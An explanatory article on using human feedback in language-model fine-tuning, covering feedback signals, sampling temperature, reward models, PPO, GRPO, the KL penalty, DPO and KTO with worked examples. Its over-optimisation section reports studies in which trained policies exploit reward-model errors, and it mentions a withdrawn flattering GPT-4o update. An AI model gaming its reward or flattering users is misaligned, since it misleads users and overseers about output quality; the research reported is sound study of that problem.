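# How human feedback is used in language-model fine-tuning: policy updates, sampling temperature and confidence

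## Feedback signals and the parts of a system they can change

Human feedback is any record of how people judged or reacted to a language model's output. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and developers retrain the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also use the same judgements to choose a setting that controls how the system picks its words, to correct how confident the system appears, or to decide which of several finished models to release. These uses act on different parts of the system, and telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how a language model produces text.

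### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws the token that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

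Before the softmax step the system can divide every logit by a number T, the sampling temperature. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the formula that Holtzman and colleagues give in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) amounts to

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of following the words "The capital of Australia is": Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the distribution sharpens to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 it flattens to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ratio between two probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T, so the tokens keep the same order at every temperature.

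Two other common settings exclude the least likely tokens. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) explains that top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p.

Temperature is easily confused with confidence. *HPC-Coder* (2023), a paper on language models for parallel programming, describes temperature as controlling how "confident" the model is in the token it samples. A low temperature does concentrate probability on the leading token, but an operator who lowers T to 0.5 for steadier output learns nothing about how often "Canberra" is right. Whether 0.67 or 0.87 is the better figure to report depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

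### Weights and settings

The logits come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training first sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, and most work with human feedback happens there. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes post-training as a set of stages that start from the pre-trained model and produce a series of saved versions, or checkpoints.

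Researchers borrow the term "policy" from reinforcement learning. Here it means the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A policy update uses feedback to change the model's weights, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

Weights are parameters, which means that training finds their values. A hyperparameter is a value that someone sets from outside that training. Sampling temperature, T, is a hyperparameter, and so is β, the strength of a penalty that keeps a retrained model close to its earlier self. Changing β requires training again, which produces new weights, whereas T can change from one request to the next without changing the weights.

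A change of setting can still reach every customer at once. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p in its API from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models in 2025, to improve answer quality and reduce tool-use errors. The notes do not state whose judgement of quality led to the change, so it was not necessarily a response to users. Customers cannot always change these settings themselves. A developer's post in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message in which OpenAI's API rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as values that this Anthropic model ignores.

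Feedback within a conversation can improve a model's replies without changing its weights or settings. If a user types "no, I meant the other Cambridge", the next reply will probably be better, because the correction is now part of the text from which the model computes its logits. The effect does not carry over to a new conversation unless the product has stored the correction and puts it back into the prompt.

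### What a judgement carries

A feedback signal is a record of human feedback, such as a comparison, a score or a click. Signals differ in how much information they contain, and no later training step can recover from a signal information that it doesn't contain.

The standard signal in RLHF is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents the possible results with three symbols, for first preferred, second preferred and equal. Researchers generally assume that people find comparing responses easier than giving an absolute score. However, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a comparison omits the strength of the preference and the reasons for it. A comparison is also purely relative, so both responses may be wrong,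 and the "chosen" one only less so. Some interfaces do ask how much better one response is, but developers may discard the answer. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early RLHF work collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

A rating is a number given to a single response, say from 1 to 10. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, but the two signals are not fully interchangeable. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, once one at a time and once in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different rankings in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they can see a rival answer. That explanation is plausible, and it means that the layout of the rating page helps determine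 which responses people appear to prefer.

A thumbs up or down is a two-value rating that is quick to give, but a thumbs-down does not distinguish a false answer from a rude or long-winded one. Written feedback can make that distinction. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey, gives the example "Misses the ethical concerns" and argues that neither scores nor rankings capture this kind of detail about what is wrong with an output. A user or annotator can also rewrite the response, and the edited version forms a ready-made pair with the original.

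All of these are explicit signals. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from implicit signals, which people give without meaning to instruct and which developers have to interpret. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code probably found it useful. Someone who presses "regenerate" wanted something else or was just curious. Someone who closes the window may have got the answer or given up.

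Users also give feedback in their next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), sort this feedback into praise and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the scheme to whole conversations from two public logs. They found feedback in the second user message of 43 of 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where people test models against one another, and 30 of 34 from WildChat, a log from a free chat service. Most of the feedback was negative, but the scheme favors that result because it counts requests for clarification as negative, even though Don-Yehiya and colleagues place them somewhere between praise and complaint.

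Praise was the more problematic signal. When Liu and colleagues inspected it by hand, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a developer who trained a model towards all praised responses would reinforce some of that compliance. Sorting the signals automatically adds error. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly labelled user messages as positive, negative or neither only 55 per cent of the time in full conversations; a current model might well do better.

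Implicit signals still carry some information. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treated long user replies as a sign that a chatbot had said something worthwhile, and used this signal to select new responses. Human judges preferred these to responses selected by the model's own probabilities in 37.0 per cent of cases, preferred the latter in 29.5 per cent, and judged the rest to be ties. The gain was modest, and some of the responses selected using implicit signals were off-topic or unfriendly.

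### Who gives the feedback

Paid annotators follow written instructions and work on prompts that suit the developer's plans. They usually judge outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Their work is expensive, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Lambert adds that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models.

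Feedback from users costs little and comes from real tasks, but users don't follow annotation guidelines, and their own purposes affect the feedback they give. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, the prompts behind positive feedback were of higher average quality than the rest. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they were of the lowest average quality, because many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules. Positive feedback therefore means different things depending on where a developer collects it.

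### Routes into the system

A route is the way a feedback signal enters the system. The table sets out five, which developers often combine.

| Route | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by way of a reward model | The weights, after a second model has learned from human judgements to score any response | The sampling settings |
| Weights, trained directly on judged outputs | The weights, with no separate scoring model in between | The sampling settings |
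| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p or a similar value | The weights, and so the logits for any given text |
| Confidence correction | The confidence that the system reports for an answer | Usually the weights and the answer itself |
| Choice among candidate models | Which model serves the users | The weights of each candidate |

The reward-model route is the classic form of RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into learning a reward function from people's rankings and then adjusting the model to make preferred answers more likely and unfavoured ones less likely. The entry on confidence includes "usually" because developers can also train a model to word its certainty differently, which changes its weights.

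Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People who see all three prefer B, so we can compare the routes by how each can affect the chance that the model produces B. For simplicity, each response is a single token, so the temperature formula applies to it directly.

Retraining the weights can make B more probable than A. If the training uses a reward model, the size of the shift depends on the scores that B and the other answers receive and on how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Training directly on examples of B, or on pairs in which B is preferred to A, can also reverse the order. A change of temperature cannot. Raising the temperature T brings B's probability closer to A's and also raises C's, but A remains the most probable. A confidence correction may leave all three probabilities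 unchanged and change only how sure the system sounds when it answers A. This correction needs a different sort of judgement, since people's preference for B does not establish that A is false. Choosing among candidate models helps B only if another candidate gives it a probability above 0.3.

Suppose a user sees B and clicks the thumbs-up. That click might become a training example for a reward model, or train the policy directly. It might also count towards a decision to raise the temperature, or as a vote between two versions of the system without changing either. If developers treat approval as a sign of correctness, they might use the click to check the system's stated confidence. The sentence "Your feedback improves the model" could describe any row of the table. Lambert says that some applications train future models on preferences collected from users, while others use them only for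 evaluation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training, analysis of the service, research and the study of user behaviour as possible uses of such a click.

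## Reward models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response the language model generates during training, and there are far more responses than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of further human judgements. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. This cycle repeats many times without anyone reading the responses.

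### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by swapping the final layer, which produces the logits, for one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and a response y, call that number r(x, y). The standard way to get from comparisons to such numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

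P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. To fit the model, developers adjust its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where y_w is the response that the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

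The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the response people preferred leads by 1 point, and 1.31 when it trails by 1 point. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, with the largest adjustments where it trails by the most.

In the example with three responses, suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1 and gives A and C a score of 0. These scores fit a group of annotators who choose B over A 73 per cent of the time and split evenly between A and C. A single comparison doesn't record how strongly an annotator prefers one response, but the split over many comparisons gives an imperfect estimate. If every annotator chose B over A, the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap between their scores grew, so the final gap would depend partly on when training stopped. The scores also hide disagreement, because they would be the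 same whether 73 per cent of annotators always preferred B and the rest never did, or all of them shared a mild preference for B.

Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 1 has no meaning on its own.

### The policy-gradient step

The policy should now change so that its expected reward rises. The reward model scores whole responses and offers no corrected text to copy, so the algorithm has to learn from the policy's own attempts. It draws a response, scores it, and subtracts a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. If the result is positive, it moves the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, and if negative, in the opposite direction. The size of the move is proportional to the result. Writing θ for the weights and J for the expected reward, the average direction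 is

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where π_θ is the policy, E stands for the average over responses drawn from it, and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. The difference r(x, y) − b is the advantage of the response. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction unchanged and makes individual estimates less noisy.

In the example with three responses, suppose the logits themselves are the weights. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.3. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, or −0.18 for A, +0.21 for B and −0.03 for C. Adding these gradients to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. A second step, calculated the same way, makes B more likely than A.

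Real training draws a batch of responses and often takes several steps on it, by which time the policy has moved away from the one that produced the batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a batch can change the policy. Let ρ be the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the algorithm drew it, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

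min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a hyperparameter. With ε = 0.2, a batch drawn when B had a probability of 0.3 offers no further gain once B passes 0.36. To go higher, the algorithm needs a fresh batch. PPO also trains a value function, or critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward and so supplies the baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and does without the critic. It draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

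Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If ten draws produce six As, three Bs and one C, and only B earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each B an advantage of +1.53 and each other response −0.65. GRPO saves considerable computing resources by omitting the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the policy, but Lambert observes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt. Groups in which every response earns the same reward are wasted because all their advantages are zero.

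### The KL penalty and its optimum

If expected reward were the whole objective, the best policy would answer B every time. More generally, it would always produce whatever the reward model scores highest, including anything that it scores highly by mistake. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this training:

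J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The hyperparameter β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and deriving it takes only a few lines. For a single prompt, put both terms under one sum:

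J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are positive but don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Its probability for each response is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

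With β = 0.5, the factor for B is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the factor for A and C is 1. Multiplying the original probabilities by these factors gives 0.6 for A, 2.217 for B and 0.1 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 2.917, gives new probabilities of about 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034. B was half as likely as A and is now nearly four times as likely. A is still six times as likely as C because the two have the same reward. A change of temperature would have altered that ratio.

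The optimal policy does not answer B every time because the added KL penalty would exceed the added reward. The new policy has an expected reward of 0.76 and a KL divergence of about 0.45, so its objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or roughly 0.54. A policy that always answered B would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.60, for an objective of 0.40. The feedback makes B more likely than A only when β is below about 1.44. The new figure of 0.76 does not measure the chance that B is correct, which is one reason this kind of training can disturb a model's calibration.

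In practice, training only approaches the result the formula describes. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt affects others, and training stops after a finite number of steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula but does not use a separate reward model.

Some developers drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, omits it when training a model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Errors in a learned reward model are a stronger reason to keep the penalty than errors in a well-built answer checker, though checkers also make mistakes.

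### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI applied the whole sequence to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model trained to continue text, and produced a family of models called InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The team used these answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples.

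For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for the largest policy, which had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. PPO then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A penalty compared the policy with the supervised model, token by token.

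Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time (±3 points). The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a prompt containing worked examples, so prompting closed part of the gap. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. These figures reflect the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although labellers also preferred the PPO models to the supervised ones.

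The 40 labellers who supplied the training data also judged the results, so the models might merely have learned their tastes. But a separate group who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences. The reward model also predicted the choices of labellers outside its training group fairly well, with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for those inside it. Training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for a much higher score. However, the held-out labellers came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

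Reinforcement learning lowered performance on several public language benchmarks, and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing in further training on ordinary text. The same human judgements also affected the supervised stage, because the team used reward-model scores to choose which supervised model to keep.

### Human preferences alongside other rewards

InstructGPT's reward came from human comparisons, with the KL penalty subtracted. In recent training, human preference is often one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking a mathematical answer or running code, and from rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a good response. A language model acting as judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is typically the weighted share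 that it meets:

R(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k

where s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of that criterion.

Each source of reward covers a weakness in another. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference reward models as broadly applicable but opaque and dependent on human labels, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check. Combining them can reverse the effect of a preference. If a checker finds that A is factually correct and adds 1 to its reward, A and B both have a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy then gives probabilities of about 0.66 to A, 0.33 to B and 0.01 to C. The update now makes A more likely, even though people still prefer B.

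Human judgements can also shape rewards indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model's reward depends on whether the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected, whether it has the right format, and how a model judge rates its quality. The finished rubrics then supply the rewards for training a report writer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. Both methods use comparisons to learn how to judge outputs, and neither trains the policy on a score fitted directly to people's choices.

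The reward can leave out human preferences entirely. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, the reward combines rubric scores assigned by a model with terms for format, citation quality and use of search tools. A company that says it used reinforcement learning may therefore not have used human feedback.

There is less evidence about what large companies do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, model-generated judgements and programmatic checks matter in large-scale post-training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites reports from Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi when it lists style, consistency and length as things a developer might reward besides correctness. These references indicate what companies have tried, but not how much weight they give human comparisons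 relative to other parts of the reward. That weight determines whether people's preference for B has any visible effect.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited sample of judgements, so it will score some responses wrongly. Suppose B is the only good answer, with a true value of 1, while A and C are worth 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C 1.2, perhaps because C is long and confident. The formula for the optimum then gives these results:

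| Policy | A | B | C | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.29 |

A moderate update nearly doubles the true value despite the reward model's error. A stronger update raises the reward model's score further but leaves the language model slightly worse than it was at the start. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

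Tests on ordinary responses can easily miss a reward model's errors on rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case in which the flawed answer starts with a probability of only 2 per cent. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly and looks trustworthy until training shifts probability to the rare one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, because training concentrates probability there. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

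Measuring over-optimisation with real people would require a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

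With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The benefit of best-of-n sampling peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so over-optimization reduced their benefit less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

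The team found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, which acted much like stopping the training early. This suggests that the penalty's coefficient, β, which is usually described as a safeguard, only limits how far the policy moves, though the team warn that the finding may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. The experiment also leaves out a human source of error. It treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, but people may choose answers that only appear to serve them, as happened on a large scale with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

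One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the updated policy and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d across k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k, provided that a and b stay constant across rounds. Each extra round therefore adds less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in later work on repeated RLHF, where retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

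More comparisons also help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that each proxy could support. The gain closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40 per cent over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for the exact curve is weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. They tested best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of sampled responses by the formula for π*, but did not train a policy.

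In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and rubric rewards in place of a preference model. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers to medical questions during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also graded its responses to a separate set of health questions, using both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

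The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that changed with the policy could, so Yang and colleagues also examined the outputs, which had become repetitive and template-like. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the damage. Over steps 400 to 600, the average score from the stronger judge on science questions was 57.4 per cent with this change and 50.4 per cent without it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 per cent would have done better than either, but finding that peak requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

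## Training directly on preferred outputs

PPO and GRPO need new, scored responses throughout training. Several methods that need less compute instead fit the weights to a fixed set of judged responses. They differ mainly in how much they use the responses that people rejected.

### Imitating the best responses

The simplest method uses responses that people rated highly as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The loss for each response is −log π_θ(y | x), the same as for an answer that a person wrote.

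A developer who wants more examples than people can rate may use rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. The reward model is used only to select the training data. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field.

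Developers can keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the top five responses overall include two to one prompt and none to another. Choosing the top responses overall is hard to justify when the reward model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because its scores then have no common scale across prompts.

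In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the developer keeps only B. The loss is 1.20 when B has its original probability of 0.3. It is still 0.27 when B's probability is 0.76, the optimum for reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, and it reaches zero only when B's probability is 1. The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its original version, so developers have to rely on small learning rates and early stopping.

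The training data also don't include A or C. Both lose probability because the total must stay at 1, and A loses more only because it started with a higher probability. If annotators had judged A to be almost as good as B, and C to be dangerous, the training set would have been the same.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that this omission matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of rejection-sampling fine-tuning fell from 52 to 47 per cent as the training data grew from 100 to 7,500 examples, while DPO reached 78 per cent. The paper attributes the fall to memorisation without any push away from wrong answers. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such push either, and its accuracy rose from 44 to 72 per cent, so something else must have contributed. Lambert suggests an easy check for anyone using rejection sampling,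 which is to train a second model on randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on the reward model's choices does no better, the reward model's scores are not helping on those prompts.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to learn from both responses in a comparison without training a separate reward model. They started from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, written here with the prompt x included:

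π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

DPO turns this formula round and asks which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

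r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The final step replaces π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and puts this difference into the loss that would otherwise have trained the reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Training now needs only the policy, a frozen reference model and a dataset of comparisons. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

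The example confirms the algebra. With β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning optimum gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034. Their implicit rewards are about −0.535, +0.465 and −0.535. B leads A and C by exactly 1 point, as it did under the reward model, and the missing constant, β log Z, is 0.535.

The gradient shows why training settles there. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly therefore count for more. Once B leads A by 1 point, the 73 per cent of comparisons that favour B each have a weight of 0.27 and the 27 per cent that favour A each have a weight of 0.73, so their effects cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

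DPO reaches the same three probabilities as reinforcement learning only if it uses the same reference model and β. People's choices must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, with 73 per cent preferring B to A and an even split between A and C. The dataset must contain enough comparisons to estimate those proportions, and the comparisons must connect all three responses. The model must be able to produce the three probabilities, and training must continue until it does.

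If every annotator picks B over A, the DPO loss keeps falling as A's probability shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model faces the same problem, but β can limit how far the policy follows its scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a response to this kind of overfitting. IPO uses a squared loss instead, which is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.5, unanimous annotators and a reference model that makes B half as likely as A, training would stop when B was about 1.36 times as likely as A.

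### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. Suppose the dataset compares A and B but never C. At the optimum, B is about 3.69 times as likely as A. A policy that gives A 0.05, B 0.185 and C 0.765 has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, even though B's probability has fallen from 0.3 and most of the probability has gone to C.

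If each response had its own logit, ordinary training on a comparison that prefers B to A would raise B's probability and leave the logit of a third response, C, unchanged. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, and two answers to one question often share much of their wording, so lowering A's probability can also lower B's. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during DPO, with the rejected response's falling further. Researchers call the drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement.

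Some of these drops are harmless. In the example, A wins half of its comparisons with C, so it often appears in the data as the chosen response, but its probability should still fall from 0.6 to 0.206 because B is better than both. A developer who sees the chosen responses losing probability needs to find out which responses gained it.

DPO can also go wrong with unlimited and perfectly clean data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3. Almost all the comparisons are between X and Z, and people tend to prefer X. The policy can make X more likely relative to Z only by raising θ,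 which makes Y, the best response, less likely. With β = 5 and only X–Z comparisons, the probabilities would move to about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the average reward would drop from 2 to 1.94. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would instead lower θ.

A real model has billions of weights, so the example is exaggerated. But there are far more possible prompts and responses than weights, so no model can set each probability independently. The result can therefore depend on which pairs a developer collects, as well as on how people judge them. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds variables to the loss to account for what the policy cannot express. In their tests, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

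### Learning from thumbs

DPO needs pairs, whereas a thumbs button records a verdict on one response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let r_θ be log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and let z₀ be the reference point. In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026) uses, the loss for one response is

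desirable: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r_θ − z₀)))
undesirable: λ_U · σ(β(r_θ − z₀))

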